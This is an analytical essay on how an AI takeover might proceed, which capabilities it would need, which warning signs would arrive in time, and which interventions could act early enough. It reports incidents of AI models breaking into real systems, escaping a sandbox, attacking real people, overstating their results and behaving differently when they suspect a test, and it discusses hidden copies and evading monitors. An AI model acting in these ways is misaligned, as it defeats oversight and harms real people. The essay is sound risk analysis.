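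The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, is a company network with much stronger security. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network's design went through a security review and that its builders planted no route for an attacker to find. The results appeared on 1 December 2026 in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that an unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

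| Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The model succeeded in all 12 runs, but that doesn't prove it would always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time. Even 78% would be far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate.

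The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do with it. The lack of defenders matters most for a takeover, because an AI would have to keep what it had seized in many networks at once while people tried to remove it.

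A second set of tests had more mixed results. The security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 14% for Sol and 63% for Astra on easy challenges, 15% and 30% on medium ones, and 17% and 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty levels may not match what AI models find difficult.

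OpenAI rates a model "Critical", its highest risk level for hacking, if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI reported that the model's preliminary results were too strong to rule out this level.

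AI took about eight months to go from the first success on a weak network to complete success on a strong one. This suggests that the period in which AI is merely competent may last months rather than years, at least in hacking.

Karnofsky relies on a large population of AIs to make up for a lack of intelligence. This works only on tasks that each member has some chance of completing, and only if the failures don't give the attempt away. If each copy of a model has a 1% chance of breaking into a network, and the copies fail independently, the chance that at least one of 500 copies gets in is above 99%. If the task is beyond the model, more copies don't help. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are consistent with either case, but a slightly later model from the same company never failed.

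Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws first. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience now. Chan and colleagues point out that when abilities serve both sides, much depends on whether defenders can use them before attackers do.

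### Persuasion

Persuasion is replaceable too, because an AI might pay or threaten people instead, or already have authority over them. Persuasion also doesn't need to be superhuman. The AI in *AI 2027* could manage with the skill of an ordinary lobbyist, since people are persuaded mostly by how useful the AI is.

Uuk and colleagues found two studies that gave weak evidence that models can persuade people. One was a randomised trial with human participants, and the other tested whether models could lead people to bad decisions under time pressure. Neither shows that an AI could win over a wary official for months, or keep many people loyal after its aims became known.

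### AI research

An AI needs to be good at AI research if it plans to make itself superintelligent before it acts. On other routes, people do this work for it, because companies will keep building stronger models regardless of any particular AI's goals. But skill at AI research still affects how long AI will stay near human level, and so which kind of takeover could happen first.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

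In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) reported a test of whether two models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which had already been exposed to the human method, did better but still didn't match it.

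Both findings can be true because research involves several kinds of work. Chan and colleagues divide it into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. A model could lead many projects that apply known ideas and still be poor at finding new ones. This would also fit METR's finding that automation has probably sustained Anthropic's faster progress, since quicker experiments help even when people supply the ideas.

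Epoch AI's comparison is also a demanding test for the models. Many researchers may have tried and failed before the human method succeeded, and a typical researcher with the same budget might not have matched it either. Still, Bostrom's order requires an AI that can improve itself with little human help, and these two models could not do that in October. The result is poor evidence about what models will be able to do in a year, because newer models did better, although they had the advantage of knowing the answer.

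### Awareness of its own situation and concealment

An AI has no reason to hide its aims unless it understands that people could retrain it or switch it off. Every route that depends on secrecy therefore requires the AI to have some awareness of its own situation. Routes without secrecy, such as the gradual handover that Sotala describes, may not require this awareness, because the AI systems don't have to know that they are gaining power.

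Uuk and colleagues judged this awareness "weakly implausible" in the models they covered, the only one of their eight properties for which the evidence was mostly negative. Three of the six study assessments supported it, and three, including the best-designed one, went against it. Stricter scoring would change the rating to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring would change it to "weakly plausible".

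Bengio and colleagues disagree, reporting that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. The two groups differ partly because Uuk and colleagues want evidence of real self-knowledge, and a model might recognise a published test only because it saw that test in training. This distinction matters for predicting what an AI would do in a new situation, where memory wouldn't help, but it matters less to an evaluator, who gets a misleading result either way.

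The evidence for concealment is stronger. Uuk and colleagues assessed seven studies of strategic deception, and only one pointed against it. They rated it "weakly plausible" overall, and of all their ratings, this one held up best under stricter scoring. Their main doubt is that most of the studies gave the model a goal or strongly guided it towards deception. Researchers have not yet shown how often a model would deceive people without such guidance.

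Better experiments may not be able to settle this. Uuk and colleagues point out that a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities might be irresponsible, so some gaps in the evidence may be permanent. An AI also needs only enough skill at concealment to evade the people and systems monitoring it, so the same model might succeed at a careless company and fail at a careful one. According to Wiblin, METR concluded in May 2026 that models at four leading AI companies could start small rogue deployments but could not yet do meaningful damage.

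### Long-range planning

Planning comes closest to being a requirement in every scenario. An AI that means to take over has to coordinate money, access and helpers over weeks or years, time its actions, and recover from setbacks. The exception is again a gradual handover, where the systems must be good at long and complicated jobs but none of them needs a plan to gain power. A person could also supply the plan. Bengio and colleagues mention that someone might deliberately instruct an AI to undermine human control, though that person might end up in charge instead of the AI.

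In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents failed reliably on longer tasks and lost track of their progress, but that the length of task they could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Their description of these failures is already out of date, at least for computer work. Even in its fastest run on Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra worked through a complicated intrusion for more than five hours without help.

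Breaking into a network suits current models because they can try something, see whether it worked and try again. A takeover offers far fewer chances to learn by trial and error. An AI may not find out whether an official will stay loyal in a crisis, or whether rival AIs will keep an agreement, until it acts, and a mistake could expose it. The AI that ran the San Francisco shop made errors of judgement that a competent shopkeeper would have avoided, even though it didn't have to conceal anything. If newer models still make such errors, weak planning and judgement will hold back a takeover attempt for longer than weak hacking skills will. An AI would presumably not need superintelligence to avoid these errors, only the judgement of a good human manager.

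## Which warning signs arrive in time

A warning sign is useful only if people notice it early enough to act. The lead time, which runs from the detection of the sign to the point of no return, must be longer than the response takes. Suppose a sign appears 18 months before the point of no return and an effective response takes a year. People who notice the sign at once have six months to spare. People who take seven months to notice it have only 11 months left, and respond too late. (These numbers are illustrative.)

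A seven-month delay in noticing a warning sign is realistic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real computer systems during tests of hacking skill. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some files, and the company did not find the fourth case, from January, until August 2026. This delay happened even though the transcripts were in Anthropic's own records and finding them did not require outwitting a scheming AI. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

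Other signs come too late however quickly people notice them. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, robot production surges after the point of no return, and the AI doesn't need the robots until then. The same surge would come in time if an AI secretly took over one country and spent a year building robots there because it needed them to conquer the others. The lead time of a sign therefore depends on the route. Signs of a later technology, such as probes to other stars, would come too late on any route.

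### How much a sign should change people's minds

Even an early sign is of little use if it appears just as often when nothing is wrong. Suppose people start by assigning a 10% probability to their world being dangerous, meaning that some AI in it is on course to take over. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, 100 are then dangerous and 900 are not.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible worlds are dangerous, so the probability of danger starts at 10%. A sign that appears in 90% of the dangerous worlds and 80% of the others will appear in 90 dangerous worlds and 720 harmless ones, so seeing it should raise the probability of danger to 90/810, or about 11%. A sign that appears in 20% of the dangerous worlds and 1% of the others will appear in 20 dangerous worlds and nine harmless ones, so seeing it should raise the probability to 20/29, or about 69%.

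The sign that most dangerous worlds share is therefore much weaker evidence than the rare one. The strength of the evidence depends on how many times more often a sign appears in dangerous worlds than in harmless ones. That ratio is 1.125 for the common sign and 20 for the rare one. Multiplying the original odds of danger (one to nine) by the ratio gives the new odds.

The absence of a sign is also evidence, and the absence of the common sign is more reassuring than the absence of the rare one. The probability of danger falls to about 5% if the common sign fails to appear, but only to about 8% if the rare sign does, because the rare sign never appears in four-fifths of the dangerous worlds. A government that watched only for the rare sign would have good reason for alarm if it appeared, but couldn't take much reassurance from its absence.

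Robot factories would be easy to see, because they are large buildings with many suppliers, but they would be weak evidence that AI systems are misaligned. Companies will build them in almost any world where robots are good enough to replace expensive labour, whatever the AI systems are trying to do. If a robot could pay for itself within months, as Forethought estimates, profit alone would explain why factories were making more of them.

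An inspector could look for details with fewer innocent explanations, such as a factory making robots that no customer has ordered, or machines obeying commands that no manager can override. Such evidence could be as strong as the rare sign in the example. But it could also be missing from most dangerous scenarios, since an AI that the owners trust can run their factories openly.

### Comparing the candidates

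| Sign | When it would appear | Ordinary causes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot factories | Before control on some routes, after it on others | Demand for cheap labour |
| Unauthorised steps towards self-sufficiency | Before control, if the AI secures its own survival first | Few |
| Power supply outside human control | Before an AI could keep control against opponents who would cut the power | Few, though many companies own generators |
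| Chip-making outside human control | Usually after control, perhaps by years | Few, though ordinary automation may look similar |
| Unexplained computing use | Before control, if the AI runs hidden copies | Theft, faulty records, employees' private projects |
| Automated AI research | Early on routes through superintelligence | Competition between AI companies |
| Hacking skill | Early on digital routes | Demand for programming and security work |

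Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is both a distant milestone and a useful guide to near-term warning signs. Forecasters can ask how a misaligned AI would eventually manage without people, then watch for the first steps toward that. She wrote in January 2026 that if Claude Opus 4.7 tried to take over that summer, it would try to become less dependent on people, and observers could look for signs of this.

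Many of the same steps will happen for commercial reasons, which makes them hard to interpret as warning signs. Cotra doubts that regulation, company culture or physical obstacles would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI could do the work. AI would therefore soon run much of its own supply chain even if it were harmless. An AI that arranged for spare hardware nobody had asked for would be a much stronger sign than one that ran a factory on its owner's instructions. Cotra also allows that an AI might manipulate or coerce people into building what it needed in secret, in which case observers might see only people placing orders.

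An AI can put off making chips for longer than it can do without secure electricity, so the power supply is the better warning sign to watch. A private power station is weak evidence on its own, since a data centre may have one to avoid waiting for a grid connection. An inspector would need to find out whether people could still switch the station off, perhaps by asking them to do it.

Hidden copies of an AI have to run somewhere, so unexplained computing use could be an early sign on routes that involve escape. Most cases would turn out to be thieves mining cryptocurrency or accounting errors. But checking is fairly easy, and finding an AI model running without permission would be much stronger evidence than the unexplained use alone. This sign would be missing from *AI 2027*, because the developer there already gives the AI all the computing power it needs.

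Automated AI research comes early, but almost every AI company is trying to achieve it, so it is better evidence of how soon powerful AI will arrive than of what that AI will do. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that METR's November findings made him much more confident that AI would soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down.

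People outside the companies may also see this sign late. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. This may well be true, but a government relying on the public version would still have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

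Hacking skill has been easier for outsiders to test, but it may no longer be. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that his company's AI agents surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. He thinks those benchmarks measure only the most basic skills and are far from showing whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

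Harder tests also create problems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk hacking tests after agents acted against real people during one of them (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its testing. Even a pause of a few weeks matters, because one model never succeeds on the institute's hardest network and a slightly later one from the same company always does.

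The abilities in the table appear early, but they are weak evidence of a coming takeover because companies want to sell them and would develop them in nearly every scenario. Unauthorised conduct by an AI is far stronger evidence, but an AI capable of takeover would have the motive and some of the skill to hide it.

### How gradual progress could bring sudden danger

Even people who watch the right abilities may misjudge how close the danger is. Suppose a takeover requires five abilities to work at once, and each has a 50% chance of working when the AI needs it. Suppose also that this chance rises by ten percentage points a year. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them work is 0.5^5, or about 3%, in the first year. Over the next four years it rises to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. Although each ability improves steadily, the chance that all five work rises by five points in the first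 year of progress and 26 in the last.

The change is more abrupt if one requirement is missing altogether. Suppose the first four abilities each work 90% of the time and the AI completely lacks the fifth. Its chance of success is zero. If the fifth then arrives in perfect form, the chance jumps to 66%. Had the fifth arrived later, after the others had improved to 99%, the jump would have been to 96%. A late last requirement gives people more time to prepare, but less time between the first weak attempt and a strong one. (The percentages in these examples are all illustrative.)

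A single quantity can also pass a threshold. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses the example of nuclear fission. If each neutron in a lump of uranium produces slightly less than one new neutron on average, the reaction dies out, and if it produces slightly more than one, the reaction grows. If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons and each produces an average of 0.99 new ones, almost certainly none remain after 1,000 generations, whereas an average of 1.01 leaves about 21 million. Adding a little uranium is enough to move the reaction from the first case to the second.

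AI systems that build better AI systems could have a threshold like this, and so could robots that build robots. According to the companion essay, nobody knows where the thresholds for AI lie, so nobody can tell how close a current model is to one. This is a good reason to start preparing early but a weaker basis for prediction, because by the essay's own account a model three or four times larger might be enough, or AI might need an entirely different design and a decade of research.

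People who expect more warning reply that the partial abilities would show up in failed attempts. In the first year of the example with five improving abilities, 97% of takeover attempts would fail, and some of the failures would be hard to miss. This reply assumes that some AIs would try too early. An AI that gains from an attempt only if its chance of success exceeds 40%, like the one in the earlier example about waiting, would do nothing for four years and act in the fifth, when it was more likely to succeed than to fail. An AI that was impatient or misjudged its own abilities might give the world several years' notice.

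The incidents of 2026 partly support the reply. The models that broke into real systems did so during tests, where people could read the records, and long before any model could have taken over. But these models were apparently trying to complete the test rather than gain power, so their behaviour is poor evidence of how a patient AI would act. A failure also serves as a warning only once someone recognises it, and in Anthropic's fourth case that took seven months.

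### TakeOverBench

In January 2026, the campaign group PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory launched TakeOverBench, a public website intended to track the abilities together. Its list of nine dangerous capabilities comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues. The organisers say they looked for the most rigorous and relevant public benchmark for each capability. They then wrote takeover scenarios and linked each one to the capabilities it would require.

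TakeOverBench has four scenarios:

- **Weapons of mass destruction:** requires awareness of its own situation, long-range planning, hacking, self-copying and three other capabilities.
- **Persuasion and manipulation:** requires the same four and two others.
- **Self-improvement:** requires only skill at AI development.
- **Collusion between AIs in powerful positions:** requires long-range planning, awareness of its own situation and political strategy.

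Planning and situational awareness each appear in three of the lists, but not in the self-improvement list. That list seems to cover only the beginning of its scenario, since an AI that had made itself superintelligent would still have to take over somehow. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over by self-improving* claims that scenarios like that one become possible once AIs have the listed capabilities. That claim is too strong unless the AI also has the access it needs. None of the nine capabilities involves robots, chip factories or power stations. This is reasonable for a site about winning control, but it means the site can't show how long an AI would still need people afterwards.

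In spring 2026, TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* showed the following best scores:

| Capability | Best score | Model | Months since update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | 85% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 |
| Self-copying | 68% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 |
| Chemical weapons development | 66% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 |
| AI development | 61% | Gemini 3 Pro, with added software | 4 |
| Persuasion and manipulation | 60% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 |
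| Hacking | 55% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 |
| Biological weapons development | 48% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 |
| Political strategy | 23% | GPT-5 | 7 |
| Long-range planning | 12% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 |

Otto (2026) says in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* that a score of 100% would not mean a takeover, because nobody knows at what level of ability a takeover becomes possible. Most of the scores are the share of benchmark questions that a model got right, and the benchmarks differ in difficulty. So an 85% in one row and a 23% in another don't show which requirement an AI is closer to meeting.

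Several scores were already old. Otto complained at the launch that nobody had run the self-copying benchmark for almost a year, and its best score still belonged to a model from February 2025. TakeOverBench's table also has two rows on weapons but none on deception, which is one of the nine capabilities. This is the most serious gap, because many routes to takeover depend on concealed planning. The omission is understandable, since a model that is good at deception might deliberately do badly on a test of it.

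### METR's 40-hour warning level

The planning score comes from METR's measurements of time horizons, which many people use as a general guide to AI progress. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It has a model try the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the curve predicts that it will succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. It also may not have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, but on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at roughly a third and always failed at another third.

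TakeOverBench originally set its 100% mark at a horizon of eight hours. Thomas Kwa of METR objected in the comments on Otto's post that METR did not consider eight hours enough for a takeover and used 40 hours as its working lower bound. When another reader asked, he softened this, calling the 40-hour figure an initial guess at a warning threshold for AIs that copy themselves without permission and for a tenfold boost to research. The site adopted 40 hours within a week. Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of nearly five hours, would have scored about 60% on the old scale and scores 12% on the new one.

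Kwa did not know the exact reasoning behind 40 hours. He pointed out that people can't really start a viable company with a plan that takes only about a week of work. An AI with a 40-hour horizon that could do something comparable while evading detection would have to make up for its weaknesses in other ways. If he is right, AI will probably reach the 40-hour level before it can take over, as it should for a warning level.

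In May 2026 METR added a notice that time horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks at the time, so it could not reliably tell when a model had reached the 40-hour warning level. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. At that rate, a model could have gone from the end of the reliable range to the warning level in a little over five months.

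Forecasts did not give very good warning either. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, Cotra recalls that early in 2026 she expected the longest time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. The best measured horizon was then about five hours. Within a month, METR measured one of about 12 hours, though Cotra did not take the exact figure literally.

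By November, METR had added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR (2026) already had this problem in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. It had to rely partly on information from Anthropic to judge that the model was roughly on trend.

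#### Disputes about what the horizon means

Outside analysts have questioned METR's time horizon measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so if the measured horizon were 40 hours, the true one could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. With a doubling time of four months, the warning would then come almost five months too early or too late.

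Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasters should be careful about using progress through the easier range to predict progress through a harder one.

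A more basic objection is that METR's software tasks are unlike real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark results with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

If real work is the better guide, a 40-hour result on the benchmark would come long before an AI could plan a takeover, and some people might dismiss it as a false alarm. A warning that comes too early would still be a smaller mistake than a missed one. METR's results on judgement tasks are consistent with Naam's figures. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

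The rate of growth is the most dependable part of METR's work, so it is more useful for planning than for raising an alarm on a particular day. Governments could use it to estimate how many months they have to respond, and start well before any model reaches 40 hours.

### The companies' thresholds

AI companies also set their own warning levels, which they call capability thresholds. When a model reaches one, the company is supposed to strengthen its safeguards. Companies revise these rules often, so the date of each version matters.

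Cotra describes a threshold for AI research in Anthropic's July 2026 policy. Anthropic meets it if the company sees, or expects to see, its models' overall capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Automation must also plausibly be the cause, rather than extra computing power or some other input.

In the documents for its share offering, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, based on her reading of METR's report. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's estimate as roughly double speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That range is too wide to show whether the speed of progress has more than doubled.

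A threshold based on observed speed also takes time to confirm. By the time METR published its report, the faster pace at Anthropic had lasted for about a year. Anthropic's rule partly avoids this delay by also counting expected progress. An assessment of what a model can do could come sooner, but it may be inconclusive. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain.

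OpenAI's framework of April 2025 distinguished early from late evidence of self-improvement. Its highest level was reached if a model could do research better than human scientists, a leading indicator, or if AI produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024 and kept this up for several months, a lagging indicator. The framework also had thresholds for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons, but none for persuasion.

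Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covered AI research, hacking, manipulation and weapons. It also included an exploratory level for models that understood their situation well enough, and could act stealthily enough, to undermine human control. That level comes closest to the concealed planning that many takeover routes depend on. Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 also covers more than AI research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists biological threats, hacking and influence campaigns among the report's contents.

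These thresholds cover many of the early steps on digital routes and routes through superintelligence, and they rightly leave out robots and chip-making, which could come later. They measure what a model can do, and their main omission is the authority it already has, such as how many factories, power stations or government offices follow its instructions. If people gradually handed these over to an AI that never became much cleverer, the AI might gain most of what it needed for a takeover without passing any threshold.

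### Models that suspect a test

Nearly all these measurements assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, but that assumption is becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

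A model that considers whether it is being tested may not act differently because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses more direct evidence about behaviour. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal workings, then had another AI score each transcript from Anthropic's own audits. The score indicated that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic reported little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, so readers can't tell how much to discount the audit.

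If dangerous models behave better when they suspect a test, the main loss is reassurance. Return to the 10% chance of danger, and suppose that a dangerous model fails an audit 80% of the time when it suspects nothing, while a harmless model always passes. A pass then lowers the chance of danger to about 2%. Now suppose that the dangerous model recognises nine audits in ten and behaves perfectly in those. It passes 92% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance of danger only to about 9%. A failure would be just as alarming as before, but people would see far fewer of them. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

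Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident from July 2026 in which Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people unconnected to its task. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that the attack would harm real people, so a mistake about what was real does not fully excuse its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

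## Which interventions act early enough

An intervention can prevent a takeover only if it deprives the AI of something it still needs to take control. It helps most if every route to control requires that thing. Withholding something the AI needs only after taking control can't prevent the takeover, though it may improve what happens to people afterwards.

### How many techniques would people have to block?

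The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo asked how many techniques would hypothetically have to be put out of AI's reach before the overall risk fell much. He started with self-copying nanotechnology. He had seen it as just one example of how an AI might win, but it had come to seem central to many takeover stories. An AI needs some way to act on the physical world, and he thought the robots of the foreseeable future were nowhere near able to maintain a civilisation.

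Ngo doubted that blocking nanotechnology would delay a takeover for long if an AI could still manipulate people. He thought people would in effect have lost once they could no longer make their own decisions. So he added extreme forms of persuasion to the list of capabilities to block, and found that an AI could still seek military, economic, or political and cultural power.

Ngo thinks nanotechnology is central mainly because of its role in maintaining a civilisation, a task an AI could leave to people until after it had won. Nanotechnology is also very hard to develop, and Ngo found it plausible that the world would change drastically in other ways first. In the earlier example with three routes, making new physical technology impossible lowered the total risk only from 0.23 to 0.19.

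Blocking the easier routes could gain more time. In the earlier example, a digital route opens in year 5 and a nanotechnology route in year 20. If a route through delegated industry opens in year 8, blocking the digital route gains three years, and blocking delegated industry as well gains another twelve. These dates are illustrative. Ngo likewise concluded that closing a couple of the easier routes might gain useful time. A reply to him added that military, political and economic power usually take a long time to build up, with nuclear war as the exception. People have longer to notice what an AI is doing if it is limited to slow methods.

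The length of the list depends on how broad its entries are. One reader pointed out that one entry would be enough if it banned the AI from doing anything at all. Another asked what a ban on persuasion would cover, since a customer who pays an online shop has persuaded the seller to send a parcel. An AI might also find people who already wanted to serve it. Real measures are much narrower than Ngo's magic. A rule that officials must confirm unusual orders in person would prevent some deception, but it wouldn't stop an AI from giving them bad advice.

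### Limiting settings, tools and permissions

People may find it easier to control what an AI can reach than what it can do. Company thresholds depend on measuring dangerous capabilities, but Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, consider the role of capabilities and tendencies in loss of control too poorly understood to build on. They focus on three things that people decide when they put a system to use:

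- **Deployment context** is the system's job and surroundings. People should ask whether the setting is high-stakes, as in critical infrastructure, the armed forces or AI research, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems.
- **Affordances** are the system's means of affecting the world, such as an internet connection. People should ask whether the job requires each one, and consider everything the system could do with it.
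- **Permissions** are what the system is authorised to do with those means. It should have only the permissions its job requires, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege.

Suppose a power company uses an AI to schedule repairs. The AI has to read sensor data and propose dates, but it doesn't need the ability to switch off a substation. If it also orders spare parts, the company can set a spending limit and a list of suppliers. These limits would still apply if the company later installed a much stronger model, though that model might be better at getting around them.

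Every route to takeover requires the AI to affect the world outside its own computer, so restrictions on access apply to all of them, including a gradual handover, where a search for secret plans would find nothing. But an AI can get access in many ways, and one company's precautions do little good if many others don't take them.

Stix and colleagues expect that, unless society handles the pressures to use AI strategically, it will probably reach a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have enough capability, resources and access to cause a loss of control, or could get them on their own. Misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could then trigger that loss of control. People would have to keep preventing this indefinitely, through emergency plans, monitoring and limits on what the systems can affect. If, for illustration, their precautions had only a 1% chance of failing each year,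 the chance of at least one failure in 50 years would be about 40%.

#### Pressure to delegate

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that companies and governments have growing economic and strategic reasons to give AI systems wider access. Restrictions cost money every day, while the disaster they are meant to prevent may never happen. A manager who has to approve 300 of an AI's decisions a day and finds one mistake a month will probably soon approve them without reading them, and a competitor may do without the manager.

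Permissions also add up. A company might let an AI read staff records in spring, send email in summer and pay small invoices in autumn. Each permission could be reasonable for the job at hand, but together they would let the AI find people, hire them and pay them. Somebody therefore has to review everything the AI can do, not only the latest permission requested.

A law that applied to all competitors would remove much of the commercial disadvantage of being careful, at least within one country. It would do less about military competition, because a government that fears a rival's faster weapons has a reason to exempt its own.

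#### Access without permission

An AI can exceed its permissions if security doesn't enforce them. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. The Claude models that broke into real computer systems during tests also had no permission to do so.

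Restrictions depend on software that the AI can't break, which is a high standard now that one model has broken into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network in all 12 runs. In Luuk's simulation, requiring authorisation slowed the more intelligent agent by a larger factor than the less intelligent one, but the more intelligent agent always waited for permission. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems could also manipulate badly informed users into giving them more access. A company could reduce this danger by leaving decisions about access to someone who has no contact with the AI.

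When a restriction fails, people have to find out quickly. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that AI companies be able to detect their own AI agents seriously misusing computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs. It also recommends that they understand how they train and test their systems even after automating the work, tell their governments quickly about potentially catastrophic risks, and maintain strong information security. Detecting unauthorised training would help against an AI that secretly builds its own successor, but not much against one like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, which designs its successor as part of its job.

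Limits on access can act early enough on every route to takeover, which is a strong argument for them. They are most reliable while AI systems are still too weak to break them, so people would have to adopt them before they seemed necessary.

### Keeping people necessary

Governments could also try to keep AI from ever being able to run without people, for example by reserving certain jobs in AI production for humans or limiting the number of robots. This would preserve people's power to stop AI by going on strike.

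People would not have to keep every job. AI production needs electricity, chips and repairs, so they could in principle stop it by withholding their labour from any one of these. But every country capable of doing that work would have to keep the rule, or an AI could get what it needed from a country that didn't. Suppose ten countries could make the necessary chips, and each had a 90% chance of keeping the rule for a decade. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all ten kept it would be only 35%. (The numbers are illustrative.)

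The workers would also have to be hard to replace. If a law required a human operator at a power station that could run without one, the operator could not stop the station by staying at home. Governments would have to restrict the machines that could do the work, or give the operator a switch that the AI could not override. The switch might be better, because it would still work once the operator's skills were unnecessary.

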